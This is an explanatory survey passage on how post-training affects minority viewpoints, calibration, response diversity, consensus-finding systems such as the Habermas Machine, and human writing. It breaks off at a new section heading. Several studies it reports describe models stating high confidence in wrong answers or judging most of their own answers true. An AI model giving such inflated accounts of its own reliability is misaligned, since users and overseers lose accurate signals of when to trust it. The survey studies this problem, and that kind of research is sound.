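A model that favours one view by default can still serve people who hold another, as long as it changes its answer when they ask. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tests whether one-sided training damages this ability. It uses 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. Each question has two answers that express opposing cultural values.

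The team trained separate copies of each model towards each side of six value contrasts, such as individualism against collectivism. They then used new questions to measure which side the model chose by default, whether it could answer from either side when instructed, and whether it could recognise which answer expressed which side. These are the results for Llama-3.1 after SFT.

| Measure | Before | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
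|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows either side when instructed | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The starting figure of 50% comes from averaging over both directions of training. The last column shows the one-sided models after extra training only on recognising which answer matched a stated value. This restored steerability and mostly preserved the default, which suggests that developers can choose a default without giving up the alternatives. However, the recognition prompts closely resembled the steering prompts.

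The loss was much smaller when the model wrote answers instead of choosing between two. A judge rated how well the written answers followed instructions, using a seven-point scale where 4 was neutral. When the instructions opposed the training, the score fell from 6.3 to 5.1, so a model that almost never chose the opposing option could still argue for it.

Dierking and colleagues also simulated disagreement in RLHF. With the weakest KL penalty they tested (β = 0.001), the model chose the trained side by default on 92% of questions when all the labels supported that side, 93% when a quarter of the labels were reversed, and 70% when 45% were reversed. A 75/25 split therefore had about the same effect as unanimity, as the theory of the KL penalty predicts. But the team reversed the labels on randomly chosen questions, and each question still had only one label, so the simulated disagreement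 resembles random error more than a minority with consistent values.

The effect was weaker on political survey questions that divide very liberal Democrats from very conservative Republicans. Steerability fell from 46% to 31%, while recognition rose from 13% to 33%, so the two don't always decline together. The researchers ran each configuration only once, which leaves the random variation unknown. They also deliberately trained on one side, whereas commercial post-training combines many goals.

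### Combining the preferences of different countries

Another way to protect minority views is to change how training combines the rewards from different groups. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, compared four ways of doing this, treating each country in Pew's global surveys as a group. In federated training, each group keeps its data and sends only rewards to a central server. A small model for each country predicted that country's preferences and scored the answers of the main model, Gemma-2B.

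In one task, Gemma ranked four survey options by popularity. It earned 0.4 points for getting the first position right, 0.3 for the second, 0.2 for the third and 0.1 for the last, so a perfect ranking scored 1. The adaptive rule in the table gives more weight to countries that the model has done poorly for so far.

| How training combined the rewards | Average score | Worst-served country |
|---|---|---|
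| SFT only, no rewards | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Minimum | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Maximum | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Adaptive | 0.61 | 0.45 |

Although the adaptive rule had the highest average score, plain averaging had the highest score for the worst-off country. Srewa and colleagues conclude that the adaptive rule protects that country most, citing a worst-group score of 0.61, but their table lists 0.61 as the average score. The minimum rule resembles MaxMin-RLHF, except that it picks the lowest reward separately for each question. That does not necessarily help the country with the lowest overall score, which may be why the minimum rule did worse than plain averaging on both measures.

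The differences are only a few hundredths, and the task limits what any rule could achieve. Gemma is asked what "a typical group" would choose and is never told the country, so it has to give the same ranking for every country, even when countries disagree. Naming the country in the prompt would let the model answer differently for each one, which is the steerable ideal.

### Should every minority view survive?

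Some minority answers are false or harmful, and a model that reproduced every opinion in proportion would repeat them. Santurkar and colleagues note that a closer match to human opinion on their own measure could mean matching racist views. From this perspective, averaging is a useful filter because it removes many fringe errors without anyone having to decide which opinions are acceptable.

This filter selects views by how common they are, which is not a reliable guide to their merit. Suppose 10% of people hold a false belief about a medicine, while another 10% know about a real but rare side effect. A majority vote removes both. If most people held the false belief, the vote would make it the training target. Sampling views in proportion to how many people hold them has a similar weakness, because it repeats a popular harmful view more often than a rare harmless one.

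With an explicit filter, a developer first rules out answers for a stated reason, such as falsehood or danger, and then decides how to represent the rest. This keeps the acceptability of an answer separate from its popularity. Under Sorensen and colleagues' definition of a reasonable answer, suggestive evidence can qualify an answer that few people hold, and safety rules can exclude one that many people hold. They propose the same limit for models that match a population's views.

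Answers that pass the filter don't all deserve equal emphasis. Giving a weakly supported claim as much space as a well-supported one creates false balance. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has, though they note that models at the time struggled to do this.

Someone also has to decide which views to exclude, and the HateXplain annotators often disagreed about where that boundary belongs. A filter trained on their majority labels would again let the majority decide. Writing the rule down doesn't settle such disputes, but it lets people challenge the reason for excluding a view, which nobody has to state when using a frequency cut-off.

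## What happens to a model's uncertainty?

A model that stops giving a minority answer may also stop signalling doubt. People use "uncertainty" for four different quantities, and the answer depends on which one they mean.

Suppose a town charges a road toll, and someone asks a model whether the toll cut traffic in its first year. The invented values in this table show how far the four can differ.

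| Quantity | How to measure it | Value for "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Read the probability the model gives to "yes" as its next word | 90% |
| Spread across samples | Ask the question ten times and group the answers by meaning | 8 of 10 |
| Stated confidence | Ask the model how sure it is | 95% |
| Share of people who hold the view | Survey the residents | 60% |

The 60/40 split among residents doesn't make it 60% likely that the toll worked. Traffic counts could settle that question, and a model trained on them should then give a probability close to 0% or 100%, whatever the residents believe. If the question were how many residents think the toll worked, the right answer would be 60%, and a model trained on the survey could give that answer with 99% confidence. Surveying more residents would only measure the split more precisely, whereas more evidence about a fact usually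 moves its probability towards 0% or 100%.

For a one-word answer at ordinary sampling settings, the token's probability matches the share of samples that give that answer. The two differ for longer answers, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" start with different tokens but mean the same thing. They also differ when a model reasons first. By the time it writes the final answer, its reasoning may have made that answer nearly certain, even if another attempt would have reached a different one.

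### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule grades a probability against what happened. It is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the true probability. Log loss and the Brier score are both proper, and lower is better for each. The Brier score is (q − a)², where q is the stated probability and a is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

Suppose 70% of people answer "yes" to a question and 30% answer "no". A model that gives a 70% probability that a randomly chosen person says "yes" has an expected log loss of −0.7 log 0.7 − 0.3 log 0.3 = 0.61. A model trained on the majority label might give 99%, for an expected loss of −0.7 log 0.99 − 0.3 log 0.01 = 1.39.

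| Probability given to "yes" | Log loss | Brier score | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 99% | 1.39 | 0.29 | 0.30 |

The overconfident model, which gives 99%, has twice the log loss of a model that always gives 50%. Accuracy would not reveal the problem, because the 70% and 99% models both pick "yes" and are both right 70% of the time. Absolute error would not reveal it either, because it isn't a proper scoring rule and gives the 99% model a better score.

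### Training on the split instead of the vote

Language models usually train on log loss, which is a proper scoring rule, but a proper scoring rule alone doesn't prevent overconfidence. If most people answer "yes" to a question and a developer replaces every answer with the majority's, all the labels become "yes" and the best-fitting probability of "yes" is 100%. The loss then measures how well the model predicts the majority answer rather than how well it predicts the spread of people's answers.

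Larger panels make this distortion worse. If annotators vote on many questions like this one, "yes" wins about 78% of the time with panels of three and about 98% with panels of 25. A model that cannot tell the questions apart learns those figures instead of 70%.

A soft label keeps the split, so the training target is 70% "yes" and 30% "no". The expected log loss is then lowest when the model predicts 70% "yes", as it would be if the model trained on each person's answer separately. In the hate-speech experiment by Muhumuza and colleagues, training on vote shares only slightly reduced the classifier's confidence when it confused hateful and offensive posts.

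The gain may be this modest partly because three annotators give a poor estimate of how opinion is split. If 70% of people would say "yes", all three annotators will still agree 37% of the time, and the soft label will then show no disagreement. The estimates are right on average, but a flexible model can fit the sampling error in each label.

Soft labels also record only what the annotators think. If the residents split 60/40 on whether the toll cut traffic, a label based on that split would train the model to report their beliefs as if they measured the strength of the evidence. To be calibrated on facts, a model needs labels that record whether answers were right.

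### Before and after post-training

The best-known evidence that post-training harms calibration is a pair of plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). They cover part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. OpenAI grouped the answer options by the probability GPT-4 gave them, then plotted how often the options in each group were correct. The probabilities closely matched the accuracy before post-training, but much less closely afterwards. The two versions did about equally well on a separate set of multiple-choice exams, so a general loss of ability does not explain the worse calibration.

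These curves describe token probabilities. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) instead sampled a model's answers and found the most common meaning among them. They then checked whether, for example, meanings shared by 70% of the samples were right 70% of the time. They tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets. Base models were reliably calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step. Post-trained models were not reliably calibrated either way.

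Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation starts from log loss. If a model assigned 70% probability to one meaning on questions where that meaning was right only 60% of the time, shifting some probability away from it would reduce the loss. Pretraining should make such an easy improvement, provided that the model can predict which answer it will give before it starts writing. Step-by-step reasoning breaks that condition because the model has to work through the problem before it can predict its answer. The researchers fully proved one of the argument's three steps and have weaker proofs for the other two.

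Preference training doesn't give a model the same incentive. The KL-penalised objective amplifies majority preferences, and Slocum and colleagues report that Soft Preference Learning, which weakens this effect, also improves calibration. But a model can become overconfident without any averaging. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points more on average than admitting ignorance.

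The damage is at least partly reversible. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) started with Qwen3-4B, which its developers had already trained with reinforcement learning, and trained copies with SFT, GRPO and DPO on the same data. The data included exercises in which the model judged its own answers. The paper measured expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across answers grouped by confidence. SFT reduced the error to 0.034. GRPO also reduced it, mainly by making the model more accurate.

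### Frontier models in 2026

Outsiders usually cannot see a commercial model's token probabilities, so recent tests rely on stated confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 models and asked for a probability with each answer. Some questions are calculations or puzzles about moving objects. Others ask for a particular word in a novel or the colour of a street kiosk on a given day, where a model should often indicate that it is guessing.

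Picking one of the four options at random with 25% confidence gives a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, while five models did worse than random guessing. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last, at 0.367. In the GPT-5 family, the low reasoning setting scored 0.141 and the two higher settings scored about 0.12.

One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. That is better than it looks, because the Brier score also rewards accuracy and the volunteer got only 70.5% of the questions right. Stating 70.5% confidence every time would have scored 0.208. For Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which got 82.7% right, the same calculation gives 0.143. The volunteer's confidence therefore separated right answers from wrong ones much better than Gemini's did.

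Newer models can still be badly overconfident. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in almost every answer. When the evidence was clean, those answers averaged 98.5% confidence and 82.9% accuracy. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on clean evidence and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

Predicting success on research problems is harder. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. They removed 13 that were already solved or badly stated. The model put its chance of resolving each of the remaining 87 at 61.7% on average, but it resolved only nine (10.3%). Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would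 have scored by forecasting 50% for every problem.

Some of this gap probably arises because a model searching for problems it can solve will tend to pick those whose difficulty it has underestimated. Its forecasts were still better than guessing at separating successes from failures. Khaitan and colleagues calculated an AUROC of 0.714, which is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would give 0.5. The model resolved 24% of the problems it gave itself at least a 75% chance of resolving, and 7% of the rest.

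These tests show that overconfidence persists, but not whether post-training harms calibration more or less than it did in 2023. None of them compares a model with its own base version, and they measure stated confidence, whereas OpenAI measured token probabilities.

### When every sample agrees

A user can sample several answers from a model and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty, instead of asking the model how sure it is. Semantic entropy, a common version of this method, groups the answers by meaning and computes −Σ p log p, where p is each group's share of the answers. If ten answers split six to four between two meanings, the entropy is 0.67, and if all ten agree, it is 0.

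The method fails when a model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer. If the model gives ten matching right answers to one question and ten matching wrong answers to another, both questions score 0. No method that uses only the differences between samples can then distinguish the right answer from the wrong one.

In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) measured how often this happens on 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. All ten answers fell into one cluster on 1.0% of the questions with the base version of Qwen3-14B, and on 28.5% with the instruction-tuned version. The average number of clusters fell from 9.3 to 3.6. When Liu used semantic entropy to detect the tuned model's wrong answers, the AUROC was 0.511 (95% interval: 0.419 to 0.594).

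The 28.5% and the 0.511 come from different ways of grouping answers, so the collapse into one cluster can't be assumed to have caused the near-chance score. For the 28.5%, Liu counted answers as the same if they shared enough pairs of adjacent letters. For the 0.511, a classifier grouped answers that implied each other, and it put all ten together on only 9% of the questions. It found some disagreement on the other 91%, yet the overall score was still close to chance.

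Results on all 790 TruthfulQA questions support the same conclusion. Even where the letter-pair method found more than one cluster, the entropy score's AUROC was only 0.572. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a similar AUROC of 0.58 and attributes it to the benchmark. TruthfulQA targets misconceptions that models have learned from human text and repeat with confidence, so there may be little uncertainty for any sampling method to detect.

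Short answers also made the collapse look larger. The main experiments limited answers to 40 tokens. In a check on 50 questions, raising the limit to 200 reduced the one-cluster rate from 32% to 8%, but part of that drop is due to length alone, because longer texts share fewer letter pairs by chance. In a separate test of Mistral-7B with the longer limit, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.639.

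Liu also compared training stages, using two other model families because Qwen's developers have not released an SFT-only checkpoint.

| Stage | Zephyr: one cluster | Zephyr: average clusters | Tulu 3: one cluster | Tulu 3: average clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.0% | 9.28 | 0.0% | 9.46 |
| After SFT | 1.5% | 8.63 | 0.0% | 9.02 |
| After preference training | 4.0% | 8.01 | 0.5% | 9.31 |

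Liu concludes that DPO causes the collapse and SFT does not. For Zephyr, that conclusion rests on eight questions out of 200 after DPO and three after SFT. Zephyr's average number of clusters fell by almost the same amount at each stage. Tulu 3's last stage also included reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and its average rose. The comparison is better evidence that the effect varies with the training recipe than that one method is responsible. The rates for both families were far below Qwen's 28.5%.

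Token probabilities still carried some information about errors when the sampled answers all agreed. On the full benchmark, the letter-pair method put all ten answers in one cluster for 40% of the questions. On those questions, the average uncertainty of the model's next-token predictions detected errors with an AUROC of 0.603, a weak signal but one that requires only one response. Asking the model whether its answer was true did worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.427. The model labeled 89.7% of its answers true, and 41.9% were correct.

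A developer who trains on majority pseudo-labels makes the problem worse, since that reward pushes samples towards unanimity even when the majority is wrong.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward gives a model no reason to report its doubts. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model states a confidence q with each answer and receives

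c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p². An answer with a 60% chance earns 0.36 and one with a 40% chance earns 0.16, so the model does best by giving its most probable answer with an accurate confidence.

The Brier term alone would give a perfect score to a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Adding the reward for correctness removes the incentive to give such answers. The same fix fails with log loss, because an answer with a 60% chance of being right would score at most 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would score 0. Damani and colleagues prove that their guarantee holds for suitably scaled proper scoring rules with bounded penalties, but log loss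 penalties are unbounded.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each requiring facts from more than one paragraph. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. The table compares RLCR with ordinary reinforcement learning, and with a second model trained to judge the first one's answers. "Other tasks" is the average across six datasets not used in training.

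| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Other tasks: accuracy | Other tasks: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, separate judge | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on the training task and lowered accuracy by about one point. On other tasks, it halved the calibration error compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, but confidence and accuracy still differed by an average of 21 points, which is a large gap. The separate judge was nearly as well calibrated on both the training task and the other tasks, but it requires running a second large model.

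The reward reduced error more than the prompt did. Telling the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence reduced its HotpotQA error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error rose to 0.09 when that analysis was left out of its responses.

RLCR doesn't restore variety, and its theory gives no reason to expect it to. The ideal model gives the 60% answer every time and states 60% confidence, so ten samples would all agree. A user can therefore learn about the doubt from the stated confidence, but not from comparing samples. RLCR also needs a right answer to score against, so it can't be applied to whether the town should have a toll at all.

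### Matching a known mixture

*MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues, 2026) directly trains the spread of a model's responses to the same prompt. The developer defines categories and a target share for each. The model writes a group of responses to a prompt, a program counts how many fall into each category, and responses from underrepresented categories receive more reward.

Kulkarni and colleagues derived four versions of this reward from different measures of the distance between the actual and target shares. Suppose the target is 70/30 and the model's responses split 90/10. The simplest version subtracts the actual share from the target, which gives the common category −0.2 and the rare one +0.2. The version based on forward KL divides the target by the actual share and subtracts 1, which gives −0.22 and +2, so a category that has nearly disappeared gets a much larger reward.

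No version can reward a category that is missing from the group. In a group of 16 responses, a category with a 10% share is missing 19% of the time, and one with a 1% share is missing 85% of the time. The team therefore began with SFT on examples from every category, but in some runs a wanted category still fell below 2% of responses.

In the main experiments, Qwen3-4B attempted mathematics problems in five human languages and programming problems in five programming languages. One target split the responses equally among all five languages, and the other split them equally among three and excluded two. Training only on correctness moved the model towards Chinese on GSM8K, Spanish on MATH and Python on the programming problems. Every MaD-RL run with the equal five-language target came closer to that target than the best correctness-only run did.

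The match had a price. These are the typical accuracies on 200 new problems across the four versions and both targets.

| Task | Correctness only | MaD-RL |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.7% | 80.2–84.0% |
| MATH | 46.7% | 38.1–45.4% |
| Programming | 37.9% | 31.7–35.2% |

Some of this loss is unavoidable if a model is better in some languages than in others. For example, the target that excluded Python and C++ left out the model's strongest programming languages.

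Each problem had only four test responses, too few to cover all five categories, so the close match to the equal target must describe all the problems together. It cannot show that the model would mix languages in the right proportions if someone asked the same question many times, which is what a user would need when opinion is divided. The formula allows a different target for each prompt, but each experiment used one target for all its prompts, and none used opinion shares.

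A developer could take such targets from surveys if a program could reliably sort free-form answers by position. Factual questions have no equivalent source. To set a 70% target for an answer, the developer would need to know how much confidence the evidence justifies, which is what calibration training is supposed to teach the model.

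## When is a consensus answer the right target?

Suppose two people guess how many vehicles use a road in an hour. The true figure is 100, and they guess 80 and 120. Each is off by 20, but their average guess is correct. The strongest argument for consensus targets rests on an identity that explains when this happens.

### Why a crowd can beat its members

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the guesses, m their mean and t the true value. Each person's error has two parts, x_i − t = (x_i − m) + (m − t). Squaring both sides gives

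(x_i − t)² = (x_i − m)² + 2(x_i − m)(m − t) + (m − t)²

Now average this over everyone. The middle term vanishes because the differences x_i − m sum to zero. Rearranging what remains gives

(m − t)² = average of (x_i − t)² − average of (x_i − m)²

The crowd's squared error is the average individual squared error minus the variance of the guesses. For guesses of 80 and 120 when the true value is 100, that is 400 − 400 = 0.

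| Guesses (true value 100) | Average individual squared error | Spread | Squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 and 120 | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| 120 and 120 | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| 110 and 130 | 500 | 100 | 400 |
| 100 and 140 | 800 | 400 | 400 |

The spread is never negative, so the mean is always at least as accurate as the average guesser by this measure. It can still be worse than the best guesser, as the last row shows. Individually, the first two pairs are equally accurate, but averaging helps only the pair that disagrees.

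Training models toward their average answer removes the benefit of averaging. If two guessers both switched to the average of their guesses, each would become as accurate as that average, which is why distilling a consensus can improve a model's single answers. Averaging the new guesses would then add nothing. On later questions, models that have learned to answer alike will tend to make the same mistakes, so averaging their answers will help less.

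Suppose 25 models have errors that average zero, each with an expected squared error of v, and any two models' errors have a correlation of ρ. The expected squared error of their mean is v(ρ + (1 − ρ)/25). With v = 400 and independent errors, this is 16. If training halved each model's expected squared error to 200 but raised the correlation to 0.5, the expected squared error of the mean would rise to 104, more than six times as large.

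A consensus target therefore suits questions that have a right answer, when errors vary from sample to sample and the user will see only one response. The identity requires a true value t, and there isn't one for whether a town should charge a road toll. A consensus on that question would have to be justified in another way, such as by a group's need to act together.

### Systems that look for common ground

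Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, trained a model to write statements that small groups in the UK could accept. It worked as follows:

1. Each member of a group of four or five wrote a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower speed limits.
2. Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, read the opinions and wrote 16 candidate statements.
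3. A reward model predicted how strongly each member would agree with each candidate, given that member's own opinion.
4. A program averaged the predictions and chose the candidate with the highest average.

Unlike an ordinary reward model, this one made a separate prediction for each person, so their disagreements remained visible until the last step.

More than 70% of the time, groups preferred the chosen statements to those of models that had only been given instructions or examples. Participants preferred their favourite model statement to their favourite of the other members' opinions 65% of the time, although members had not written those opinions to win agreement. In 40.8% of the rounds that began with a divided group, the model produced a statement that every member at least somewhat agreed with.

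The researchers sometimes left out the opinions of one or two group members without telling those members. The excluded members' agreement with the model's statement was 0.47 points lower on a seven-point scale, though their ratings of its quality hardly differed. The model was therefore tailoring its statements to the particular group, and they were less suitable for people whose opinions it had not received.

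A compromise can omit a change that most participants want, as happened in one randomly chosen example. Of three people asked about speed limits, one wanted lower limits generally, one wanted some limits lowered in built-up areas, and one was mostly content with current limits. The model's statement was that current limits were appropriate, but that there should be stricter enforcement and more education about fuel use and pollution. It included some of the reasons for lower limits but did not propose lowering any, though two of the three people had supported doing so in some form.

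Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, developed the approach into the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. The system predicts how each member would rank the candidate statements, then uses these rankings to simulate an election under the Schulze method, a voting rule based on pairwise contests. The members then rank the leading statements themselves and criticize the winner in writing. The model revises the winning statement, and the members vote again.

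The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators had training and a financial incentive but were not professionals. Participants also preferred the revised statements to the first versions in about two-thirds of cases, so the criticisms helped.

In one set of groups, the share whose members all took the same side rose from 22.8% before the discussion to 38.6% after it. Agreement did not rise among people who only read one another's opinions. It rose even when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, which suggests that mediation increases agreement whether a person or a machine does it.

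### How much the minority counts

To measure each side's influence, Tessler and colleagues placed opinions and group statements on a line between "agree" and "disagree" in an embedding space. The minority made up 29% of a divided group on average. Its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so revising the statements in response to criticism gave the minority more than its proportional share of influence. The weights are approximate, because an opinion's place on the line explained only 41% of the variation in participants' stated positions.

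People's own views moved toward the majority more often than toward the minority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of the divided rounds, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%. A minority can therefore strongly influence the wording and still lose supporters.

These averages don't protect the minority in any particular group. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) point out that the Schulze method lets even a slight majority override everyone else. Suppose a model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If voters see the neutral statements as interchangeable and 51% prefer the insult, the method selects the insult.

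Chooi and colleagues propose choosing only from the proportional veto core, which gives each group a veto in proportion to its size. A group of 30% of the members can block a statement if they all prefer more than 70% of the possible statements to it. In the example, the 49% who oppose the insult prefer 99% of the statements to it, well above their 51% threshold. The guarantee depends on which statements count as possible, so whoever chooses the model that writes them influences what a minority can block.

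In tests with simulated voters, the Schulze method sometimes chose statements that sizeable groups would have blocked. Statements that a language model wrote to express common ground usually did well, except when the model was poorly matched to the population.

### A joint statement and a personal question

Suppose a residents' panel must send the council one statement about the toll. A toll for lorries only might be the best option available, even if nobody proposed it at first, and the members can read it, object to it and vote on it. This hybrid scored higher than either real position in the earlier centroid calculation, which would be useful to such a panel.

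A resident who privately asks a model whether to support the toll doesn't have to compromise with anyone, though other people's opinions may be useful evidence. An answer that recommends charging only lorries leaves out the two positions that people actually hold and the arguments the resident needs to choose between them.

The two cases also differ in who agreed to the averaging. Panel members see how the system has combined their opinions and can correct it. Annotators in ordinary preference training rarely see the result of pooling their judgments, and most of the model's users never contributed judgments.

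An individual can still want to know the consensus, for example when asking what most specialists recommend. The model should then report it as the majority view among specialists and say how many disagree. Presenting it as the only reasonable view would make a divided group look unanimous, a problem with consensus statements that Bakker and colleagues warn about.

Even for a group, agreement may be the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's objection that Habermas treated consensus as a precondition for good discussion and did not think discussion should be organised to produce it. Tessler and colleagues respond to the broader worry about aiming for agreement. They say that a group statement can describe several opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair record of their disagreement. But selecting statements for approval does not specifically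 favour such a record over a vague statement that offends nobody.

### Which tasks call for the same answer?

*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) sorts requests by what kind of difference between responses would matter to a user.

| Kind of task | Example | What can usefully differ |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | Nothing |
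| Several correct answers | Any Spanish-speaking country | The answer |
| Random choice | The roll of an imaginary die | The outcome |
| Problem with a checkable solution | The number of divisors of 196 | The method |
| Open-ended problem or design | A comfortable room that uses little energy | The approach |
| Encyclopedia question | Why Isaac Newton is famous | The factual perspective |
| Creative writing | A riddle | Plot, tone, genre and so on |
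| Advice or opinion | A Mother's Day gift | The viewpoint |

The question of whether the toll reduced traffic belongs in the first row, and the question of whether to keep the toll belongs in the last. Only requests in the first row should get completely uniform responses. In the fourth row, the final answer should stay the same, but a student may benefit from seeing a second method. The scheme classifies requests without considering who will use the response, so it has no category for a group that needs one joint statement.

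To test the scheme, Jain and colleagues asked 11 people whether pairs of responses differed in a way that mattered, without telling them about the categories. Language models given the relevant row's definition matched these judgments closely, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.94, compared with 0.78 for embedding distance and 0.63 for differences in vocabulary.

The advantage came mainly from tasks with checkable answers. On creative writing, embedding distance had a correlation of 0.79, higher than that of two of the three language models. The test covered only 105 pairs and left out mathematics problems.

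The team then asked five models for five responses to each of 344 prompts. When given a general instruction to produce different or diverse responses, the models gave about two different answers on average to questions with one correct answer, so at least one was wrong. With instructions tailored to the kind of task, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept to a single answer on those questions. The tailored instructions also produced two or three distinct methods for mathematics problems and more varied responses to open-ended requests.

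More variety seemed to reduce quality much less when the measures of both took the task into account. GPT-4o's responses showed a large trade-off when variety was measured by vocabulary and quality by a general reward model. The trade-off almost disappeared when judges looked for differences relevant to the task and graded each response against a checklist written for its prompt. It was more noticeable for the two open-weight models, which identified the kind of task correctly only about half the time, compared with 85% for the commercial models.

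### What happens to people who write with a model

Suggestions that help each writer can also make many writers sound alike. Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, tested this by having 38 writers produce 300 essays on ten topics. They wrote some essays alone, some with the base model GPT-3, and some with InstructGPT, a version trained on human feedback. Each model contributed about a third of the text in the essays it was used for.

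The researchers reduced each essay to its main points and measured how much they overlapped with those of other essays on the same topic. The score was 0.154 for people writing alone and 0.158 with GPT-3, a difference that could easily be chance. With InstructGPT it was 0.166, a small but statistically significant rise. The writers' own points and phrases were no more alike than when people wrote alone, so the extra similarity came from InstructGPT's contributions. This suggests that feedback training caused the narrowing, although the experiment compared only one pair of models.

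In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. They analysed essays by 247 people who wrote alone, with one of these assistants, or with both in complementary roles.

| Help with writing | Gain in quality (five-point scale) | Similarity of ideas between writers |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.735 |
| One assistant | 0.33 | 0.748 |
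| Two assistants with different roles | 0.23 | 0.737 |

Using one assistant improved the essays and made their ideas slightly more alike. With two assistants, the ideas were about as varied as those of people writing alone, but the difference between using one and two assistants was not statistically significant (p = 0.065). The experiment didn't include a base model, so it can't show whether post-training caused the similarity. GPT-5.2 also graded the essays, including those it had helped with, although its scores agreed fairly well with human ratings.

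*Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a review that pools earlier experiments, estimates a larger effect. Ideas developed with AI were 0.86 standard deviations less diverse (95% interval 0.40 to 1.33). That estimate comes from only six comparisons, with 1,017 participants in total.

The loss of variety also depends on what writers are trying to achieve. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, offered bonuses for either originality or technical quality. In a trial with 400 people writing product pitches, those rewarded for originality copied less of the AI's text and produced more varied work. A smaller trial with short stories found a similar difference, but it was not statistically significant. In both trials, the AI users rewarded for originality still wrote less varied texts than people working alone, and the technical quality of their work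 fell somewhat.

Writers who rely heavily on a model can also lose their own position. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them access to a model. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people without access. Heavy users also found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them. People who used the model mainly for information or advice wrote essays much like those written without access.

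Participants chose how much to use the model, so people with weaker opinions may have relied on it more. A second experiment avoids this problem by starting from 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021. Three models revised them using the same expert feedback that the students had received. The students' revisions were small and moved the essays in many directions, while the models' were larger and moved them in a common direction. The models shifted the essays substantially even when told only to correct the grammar, and some of those edits changed the writer's conclusion.

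If residents used such a model to polish their opinions before a common-ground system combined them, the system would start with less disagreement than the residents really had.

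## How can training keep several good answers?

Soft Preference Learning, MARA and inverse probability scaling preserve variety by changing the objective that training maximises. Developers can also change the example responses, the choice of preference pairs, the credit that reinforcement learning gives each response, and the prompt. A reward model that records disagreement among annotators helps only if later steps preserve that disagreement.

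### Several responses per prompt

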